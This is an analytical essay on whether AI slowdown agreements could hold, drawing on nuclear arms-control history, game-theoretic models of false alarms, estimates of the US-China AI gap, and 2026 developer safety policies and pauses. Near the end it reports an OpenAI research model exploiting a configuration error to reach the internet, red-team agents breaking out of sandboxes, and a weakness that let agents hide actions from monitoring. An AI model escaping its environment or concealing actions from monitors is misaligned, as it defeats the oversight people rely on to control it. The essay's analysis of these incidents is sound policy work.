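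### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members

The NPT has enough members for statistical analysis. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The record is impressive, although Iraq came close to producing a weapon and North Korea had obtained plutonium before it left.

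Of thirteen statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Nuclear programs are secret and rare, so changing how researchers code a few cases can change a study's result.

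Selection is the deeper problem. Some states joined because they never wanted a bomb, while others wanted one but gave in to pressure or accepted help with nuclear power. Both kinds look the same in the data, and a state that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li's study of treaties that create regional nuclear-free zones, found direct evidence of selection. Among 109 eligible states, those with more reason to want nuclear weapons, such as a military conflict, were less likely to ratify.

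In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that do not. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. They estimated a 1.14 percent annual chance that a member would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 6.65 percent for a non-member. If these chances stayed constant for ten years, about 11 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members would start a program.

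To see how much hidden selection could explain this gap, suppose the treaty has no effect, and that states that secretly want a bomb have an 8 percent chance each year of pursuing one, while all others have a 0.5 percent chance. The estimated rates would then require about 82 percent of non-members but only 9 percent of members to secretly want a bomb. Since Fuhrmann and Lupu matched countries on observable differences, such a large remaining difference seems unlikely, though smaller ones could still exaggerate the treaty's effect.

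The treaty therefore probably restrained some states that would otherwise have pursued the bomb. But its members without nuclear weapons were mostly far from having them, and great powers threatened the violators. This is better evidence that leading AI states could restrain smaller ones than that they could restrain each other.

### What carries over to AI

How quickly a party can break out of an agreement depends on what the agreement removes. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, which would have taken years to replace. Because the test moratorium removed nothing, both sides could resume testing as soon as they had prepared. A pause that leaves every chip in place resembles the moratorium, because a company can restart a training run as soon as it has the data and code ready. Dismantling data centers would slow a violator, but it would slow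 the other parties' response by the same amount.

The moratorium is probably the closest precedent for an informal pause among AI companies. It had no text defining a violation, no right to inspect preparations and no notice period, and an informal pause would lack them too. Companies could at least agree to announce planned training runs well in advance and let outsiders check that nobody was secretly preparing one.

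Satellites found missile silos and the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden for years. Chips are similarly easier to monitor than research, so the treaty record is more encouraging for a limit on chips than for a ban on research.

Limits are harder to sustain on technology with civilian value. Intermediate-range missiles had little civilian use, so the INF Treaty could ban them without harming the economy. Biological research has many peaceful uses, which gave the Soviet weapons program some cover. An AI slowdown would delay models that companies hope to sell, so a party would give up more by complying and could explain suspicious activity as ordinary business. The NPT's exchange of restraint for civilian technology is a useful model, but Iraq showed that a peaceful program can also provide skills and cover for a secret one.

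Most of the strict arms treaties had two main parties, but countries outside the agreements still mattered. France tested its first nuclear weapon during the moratorium, and China's buildup made the United States less willing to renew limits with Russia alone, even though China's arsenal was much smaller. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development, but it would come under the same pressure if a third country began to catch up.

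The largest difference between these cases may be whether a late response still helps. The United States could answer Japan's exit years later because it had far greater industrial capacity, and it could wait out the Krasnoyarsk dispute because the radar made so little difference. Waiting did not work with North Korea, which became harder to stop as its program advanced. A violation of an AI agreement could be like Krasnoyarsk if the violator were years away from a decisive capability, and like North Korea if it were close. Governments that wait for proof strong enough to convince every ally, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, may have enough time only in the first case.

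## Misjudging a rival's progress

A government that waits for strong proof of cheating gives a cheating rival more time, but one that acts on weak evidence may punish a rival that has done nothing wrong. An agreement can therefore collapse even when both sides are keeping it.

### How a false alarm ends an agreement

In an assurance game with C = 2.5, T = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, each party wants to comply if the other does. Racing becomes the better choice once a party believes the chance that its rival is cheating is above the assurance threshold from the one-shot models, which here is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56 percent.

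Suppose each check on a rival catches cheating 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the rival is honest. A party that initially sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating has a 6 percent chance of getting a true alarm (0.1 × 0.6) and a 9 percent chance of getting a false one (0.9 × 0.1). If the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is 6/15, or 40 percent, so the party keeps complying.

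A more pessimistic party might start with a worst-case suspicion of 20 percent. It would then have a 12 percent chance of a true alarm and an 8 percent chance of a false one, so the same alarm raises its suspicion to 60 percent and it starts racing. An honest rival then sees a real violation and races too. The alarm triggers racing only if the party's initial suspicion is above about 17 percent, so the agreement's survival may depend on a guess made before there was any evidence.

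False alarms would be common. If two honest parties each check the other once a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 19 percent, and the first would come after about five months on average.

Clean checks build trust, however. If the pessimistic party's first check finds nothing, its suspicion falls from 20 to 10 percent, and an alarm the next month would raise it only to 40 percent. A planner who returns to the worst case every month never gets this benefit. The agreement is therefore most fragile at the start. Kaplow makes a similar argument in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) about the nuclear nonproliferation regime, whose members comply only as long as others do and learn from its record whether others are complying.

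A second check also helps. If it finds nothing, the pessimistic party's suspicion falls from 60 percent back to 40. If the checks are independent, both will give false alarms only 1 percent of the time. But analysts may well make the same mistake twice if two satellites photograph the same innocent building.

Better sensors only partly solve the problem. If the rate of false alarms falls from 10 to 5 percent, each alarm becomes more convincing, and a single alarm now raises a party's estimate from 10 to 57 percent, which leads it to race. Before the improvement, one alarm would not have been enough.

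### Why planners assume the worst

One reason is that one of the two possible mistakes can be far more harmful than the other. If being left behind were much worse than in the example, with S at −1, the threshold would fall from 56 to 20 percent. Even the party that started at 10 percent would then race after one alarm.

Planners have reason to be cautious about a rival's progress, because being cheated would be terrible. But if they also double their estimate of the probability of cheating for that reason, they count the same harm twice. Officials have a personal reason to overestimate the threat, since they may be blamed for a disaster if they miss a real one, while few people ever learn that a threat was exaggerated.

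In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that fear of being exploited is the strongest force pushing states to arm. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. He gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash program thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a temporary lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

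A state that can't see what its rival is doing can't easily rule out the worst case, so it tends to plan for what the rival could do. A developer may hide a project to protect trade secrets or to make sabotage harder, and from the outside this looks the same as hiding a violation. Planners may even leave restraint out of the analysis. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian-Afghan border that compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case where neither did.

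Institutions may also gain from a frightening estimate of a rival's capabilities. During the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its estimates of Soviet forces were usually higher than those of the army and navy. An AI developer that wants public money or lighter regulation has a similar reason to describe its foreign rivals as close behind.

These fears can reinforce each other in what Jervis calls a spiral. A state arms to protect itself and assumes its rival knows this, so when the rival arms in response, the state takes it as proof of aggression. When a senator asked in 1949 whether only an aggressor need fear the new NATO alliance, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." In an AI agreement, a party whose suspicion has risen to 40 percent might keep complying but quietly prepare to restart, and its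 preparations could then alarm its rival.

Assuming good intentions can be just as harmful. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy, partly because of how they understood the First World War.

### Punishing a rival that everyone knows is innocent

The rival in the assurance game above doesn't want to cheat, so a party can ignore a weak alarm without tempting it. In a prisoner's dilemma, ignoring alarms gives the rival a reason to cheat. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studied this problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to restrict output to keep prices high.

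Each company in the model sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price could mean that someone has cheated or just that demand is weak. The companies agree that whenever the price falls below a trigger level, they will all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everybody knows it, so every low price must be due to weak demand. The companies still carry out the punishment, because otherwise a company could produce more than its share without consequences and the cartel would fall apart. Green and Porter therefore reject the usual view that repeated price wars show a cartel is failing. In their example, which resembles estimates for American railroads in the 1880s, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year.

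The same reasoning works for a slowdown with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0) and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a shared monitor sounds an alarm in 60 percent of periods when one party cheats and 10 percent of periods when neither does. Racing for one period after each alarm is slightly too mild to deter cheating, but racing for two is enough. The parties then comply for ten periods on average and race for two, so they spend a sixth of the time racing although neither ever cheats. Each party's expected total discounted payoff is about 22.8, compared with 25 if there were no false alarms and 10 if they always raced.

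This would be a good trade-off in a market where a price war does no lasting damage. But AI companies would keep any capabilities they gained during two periods of racing, and one of those periods might produce a decisive lead or a catastrophe. Short punishments are therefore more suitable when companies are still far from the dangerous capability.

Green and Porter also mention that a cartel may do best by restricting output less than a monopoly would, because its members are then less tempted to cheat and need fewer or shorter price wars. By analogy, a milder limit on AI development might produce more restraint over time than a strict one that false alarms keep interrupting.

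### What states believed and what they later found

| Case | Belief at the time | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| **German atomic bomb** | Germany might be ahead of the United States (1942) | Germany never had a working reactor |
| **Soviet bombers** | Up to about 800 long-range bombers by 1960 (1956) | Fewer than 200 |
| **Soviet missiles** | Hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959 (1957) | 4 in 1961 |
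| **American biological weapons** | A secret program continued (1970s and 1980s) | The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969 |
| **Iraqi weapons** | Chemical and biological stocks and a revived nuclear program (2002) | No stockpiles and no active nuclear program |
| **Soviet atomic bomb** | Most likely in 1953 (1949) | First test in August 1949 |
| **Soviet satellite** | No need for the United States to hurry (before October 1957) | Sputnik reached orbit about four months before the first American satellite |

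Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found German papers showing that there was no bomb to fear. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but it continued.

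American fears of a bomber gap began partly with an air show in 1955, where the Soviet Union made its fleet look larger by flying the same aircraft past more than once. American spy planes found few bombers at Soviet bases from 1956 onward, but Congress had meanwhile voted extra money for the Air Force.

Soviet leaders also exaggerated their missile force, hoping the United States would give up the race. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that this backfired because the United States built faster when it believed it was behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. But most of the American buildup came after this discovery, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Other motives must therefore have sustained the buildup, even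 if the mistaken estimate started it.

None of these races broke an agreement. The closest precedent for a breach is the Soviet biological weapons program, which grew while the United States was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had announced the end of its own program, but without inspections Soviet officials could dismiss this as a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and concluded that they really had been abandoned. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report with the opposite conclusion. This suggests that the belief in a hidden American program was partly an excuse for a program that Soviet institutions wanted anyway, in which case American openness might have changed less than one would hope.

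Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and then couldn't prove it. Saddam Hussein's government had obstructed inspectors for years, which seemed to confirm what other governments already believed. A party that gives up a weapon needs to keep evidence that it did so.

Underestimates have been just as serious. Three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one. Analysts may also overcorrect for earlier mistakes. American analysts overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, then made forecasts that were too low for several years. Their overestimates of Iraq's weapons in 2002 followed a failure to notice its nuclear program before 1991.

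We can't infer from these famous errors how often intelligence is wrong, because historians pay less attention to accurate estimates. But the errors show that estimates can be far off in either direction, so no fixed bias towards optimism or pessimism would have prevented them.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Accurate knowledge of a rival's capability would have prevented these mistakes, but Armstrong and colleagues found that a race between hostile rivals can be riskier when everyone's capability is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to Armstrong's model and found that the result depends on how decisive a small lead is.

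As before, a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level s. The first of two states wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

Suppose the states know that they are exactly level. Each again weighs a better chance of winning against more dangerous wins. Lowering safety by a small amount now raises the chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, so with enmity e the two effects balance when

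s = 2/(me).

With e = 0.9 and m = 6, both states choose a safety level of 0.37, so the risk of disaster is 63 percent. Solving the model's equations gives a lower risk of about 46 percent if one state's capability is 0.5 higher than the other's, and about 10 percent if it is 1.0 higher. At m = 2, even equally capable rivals take no risk, because cutting corners gains them too little.

Making capabilities public therefore helps when it reveals a large gap and hurts when it reveals a small one. States that know only their own capability can't tell whether the gap is large or small. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. As in the earlier model, it is best if states don't know even their own capability.

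The paper illustrates these results with four historical cases. In one, the Space Race sped up when Sputnik publicly revealed a close rival. In another, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without starting a regional race. But South Africa's neighbors could hardly have joined such a race, and four selected cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

The model doesn't include a slowdown agreement, but it bears on what inspectors should reveal. Proof that a rival has kept to a compute limit would reassure the other side, while news that the rival is only weeks behind might tempt both to race. Inspectors could confirm compliance without revealing how close the rival is. Openness about capabilities is probably safest early on, when nobody knows which approach will work and small leads matter little. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that physicists published their work on nuclear fission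 freely until about 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable.

### How far behind is China?

Governments considering a slowdown today would struggle to agree on the AI gap between the United States and China. Estimates differ in what they measure and how they convert those measurements into months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including two whose questions developers can't have trained on. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has compared models on cyber tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), applied two indexes to Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported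 that the gap might be widening.

| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, which favors coding and agent tasks | 1.5 months |
| UK institute, reported by Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's broader index | 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average on its index since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
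| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Ahmed | Outlook in November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| scaling01 | Time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months (range 9 to 14) |

A rival's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 is six weeks behind on one index and more than five months behind on another. SPAR Research (2026) found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold between metrics, and that developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones. CAISI likewise found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in its tests than the developer's report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Independent testing can also be limited, as when CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

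The 11-month figure is an estimate of how long Chinese models will take to match an existing American model, whereas most other estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The forward-looking gap is more useful for assessing a pause because it is closer to the time a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

Some sources report the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says it has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, puts it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures can be consistent with a lag of several months, depending on how fast scores rise. A lead of 2.7 percent equals about six and a half months of progress if scores on a test rise by 5 percent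 a year, but less than three weeks if they rise by 50 percent.

People with a stake in how far China is behind also make public claims about it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. 80,000 Hours, which is sympathetic to slowing down, uses an estimate of six and a half months, so people can draw opposite conclusions from almost the same number.

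This uncertainty would make benchmarks a poor way to detect cheating. Suppose each estimate of the gap has a typical error of two months. An unchanged gap would then appear to shrink by at least three months between two measurements about 14 percent of the time. If a secret project really had closed the gap by three months, the estimates would show a change that large only half the time. Benchmarks would therefore give more false alarms and miss more cheating than the monitor in the earlier example. A follower could also catch up without cheating during a pause by learning from models the leader had already released, and the leader might mistake this for a secret advance.

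Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, as scaling01 points out. The extra two months in ChinaTalk's estimate allow for such delays, but outsiders can't be sure how long either side waits. If each side might be holding back a model for up to six months, a public gap of seven months could reflect a true gap of one to 13 months.

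A slowdown could make it even harder to judge a rival's progress. If an agreement limits only deployment, developers will keep their best models internal for longer, and public releases will reveal less about who is ahead. Each side would then have to rely on intelligence gathering or the other's word, unless the agreement let outside evaluators test internal models.

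## How AI developers and governments have behaved under competition

Anthropic once promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with ones that depend on its rivals' actions. The new wording is some of the clearest evidence of how a leading developer thinks about restraint under competition.

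### Safety promises with a competitor clause

Anthropic's old promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks that first appeared in 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy tied each level of capability to safeguards meant to keep risk acceptable. If those safeguards fell behind, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to drop the promise.

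Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be right, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

The July 2026 version of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The last row of this table isn't in the policy, but it follows from what the other three rows leave out.

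| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
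| Rivals are close and at least one isn't clearly careful | Nothing that requires a delay |

The second promise fits an assurance game, but it binds Anthropic only if the company has "strong evidence" about every close competitor, so a single secretive rival would release it from the promise. If "strong evidence" means 90 percent confidence about all of them together, and there are four who decide independently, Anthropic has to be about 97 percent sure of each.

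Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress. The promises would therefore take effect around the time a decisive lead becomes plausible, when breaking them would be most tempting. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could also pause in any other circumstances it saw fit, but a rival can't rely on it to do so.

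Anthropic can also change the policy without advance public notice, although its board must first consult the company's Long Term Benefit Trust and approve the revision. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. By comparison, the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic's earlier promise was also conditional, because the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that Anthropic had given people the impression of a binding pledge. A reader replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had described the promise as binding on more than a dozen occasions.

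Anthropic dropped the promise as it was becoming harder to keep. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published the new policy. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have concluded that nobody could measure its thresholds well enough, or it may have seen a burdensome obligation coming.

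Other developers' policies also allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals lacked them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if it could confirm that a rival had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

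If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could cause the other to keep weakening its safeguards, since each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. A third company without the rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

### Pauses that companies chose alone

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models and stopped using them internally, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways onto the live internet, and OpenAI closed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

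The pause lasted 11 days and depended on OpenAI's security, not on what rivals did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, but must have trained the model earlier, so the release doesn't show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause. An 11-day halt is also too short to show up in estimates of the gap between developers, which can easily be off by two months.

OpenAI described the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that had slowed down in response and relied on public announcements could have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI to resume.

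Outside checks were incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

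Anthropic has held back a model for longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company withheld Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, a leading developer knowingly gave up some of its advantage. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic's staff were already using the model in February, so the company could still learn from it during the delay.

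On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that the delay was a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

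This delay didn't depend on what rivals did either, though competition may have helped motivate it. One of its aims was to protect model weights from theft, and a developer that fears losing its lead has a commercial reason to do that. In Gan's model of three racing companies, delaying alone for a month lowers a company's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, so six weeks would lower it by roughly 4 percent. A company might accept that loss for better security even if it cared little about catastrophe.

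Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a good reason to believe some delay occurred. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

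Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

### Fourteen days alone, or sixty to ninety by law

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable successors, though safety and security work can continue. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model.

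If a developer trained a major model every six months, the voluntary 14-day wait would take up about 8 percent of each cycle, and the wait under the proposed law between a third and a half. One would expect this difference from a company willing to slow down much more if its rivals had to do the same. It's probably the most direct evidence here that competition limits restraint. Still, the 14-day wait may just be a cautious first trial, and a company gives up little by calling for a strict law if Congress never passes it.

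We can learn less about competition from the other cases, because safety incidents, fear of theft, the stock market listing and the prospect of regulation all gave these companies reasons to act, often at the same time. To isolate the effect of competition, we would have to compare similar developers with the same safety problem, some with a close rival and some without. We also can't count the pauses that companies considered and rejected because a rival was close.

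### Offers to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei thought he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace, but saw geopolitical rivals as the obstacle. Such offers are easy to make when the others are unlikely to join, and Tech Trenches called Anthropic's similar position in June "a pledge that never has to be kept".

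Amodei went further in his September essay, saying that Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match this step. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. In their replies, neither promised to train more slowly.

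Even the promise on evaluators has been difficult to keep. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them fully employee-like access. States face the same problem with inspections.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the call to slow down came from the company then in the lead. A freeze benefits the leader, as the earlier example of leaders and followers showed. But OpenAI also supported pacing, so a wish to stay ahead can't be the whole explanation.

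It is also unclear whether Amodei would want a full pause if everyone joined. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first objection would no longer apply if every country stopped. Thezvi wants him to say whether the other two would be enough for him to oppose a pause. If so, better verification could win his support for pacing but not for a pause.

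Competition law makes all these statements harder to interpret, because a company that hopes others will follow its restraint has a legal reason to present it as a purely independent decision. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. The one step he committed Anthropic to required no agreement with a rival. However, The Insider, relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to work together to restrain the pace. The consumers' lawsuit over an alleged pact came within a week of the essay.

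### A common limit, and an accord without one

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a mutual slowdown agreement. Developers would commit not to cross a shared capability limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring and understanding AI, and would then set the next limit. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

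He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70.

Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Log-perplexity is a model's total prediction error on a text divided by the number of tokens, so two models that predict the same text equally well can score differently. If both have a total error of 910, a model that divides the text into 1,300 tokens scores 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,820 scores 0.50 and appears to be far past the limit.

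Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this bias. The companies would still have to agree on test texts that none of them had trained on, and outsiders would need access to unreleased models to run the test. But fixing a biased measure is easier than resolving a disagreement about whether to have a limit.

Altman said that a discussion of perplexity could advance the goals of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies had signed on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as self-regulation with four layers of oversight and reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The accord sets no limit on speed, so a company can honor it fully while racing, as Gan argued. The proposals that would slow the companies down still lacked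 numbers and dates.

### Washington and Beijing

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, a preference found in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock. Trump's remark doesn't show whether he would also prefer mutual restraint to a race between both sides, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement is possible only if he would.

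American policy could change after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats made large gains in both houses of Congress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Trump could veto such a law, but the prospect of it gives companies a reason to offer milder restraint first.

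Beijing responded to the September proposal with suspicion. The Insider reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation. A column in *Global Times* called Amodei's plan part of a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Alberto attributes that phrase to Xi Jinping, but it seems to come from the column, and a column is weaker evidence of what Xi would accept.

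Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, complained in a magazine article that some countries were using national security as a pretext to deny others advanced technology. Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared, since both were published the same weekend, although The Insider treats it as a response. The complaint is still relevant to Amodei's plan, which would keep American export controls on AI chips while asking China to coordinate, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. It therefore shows how Beijing views a slowdown led by its rival, but not how it would respond to equal limits.

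During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline doesn't limit either country's development, though it could prevent some false alarms from starting a race. If an American developer lost control of its agents and they attacked Chinese systems, a quick and detailed explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. The hotline would be less useful when one side suspected a violation, because a cheating government would also claim to be innocent.
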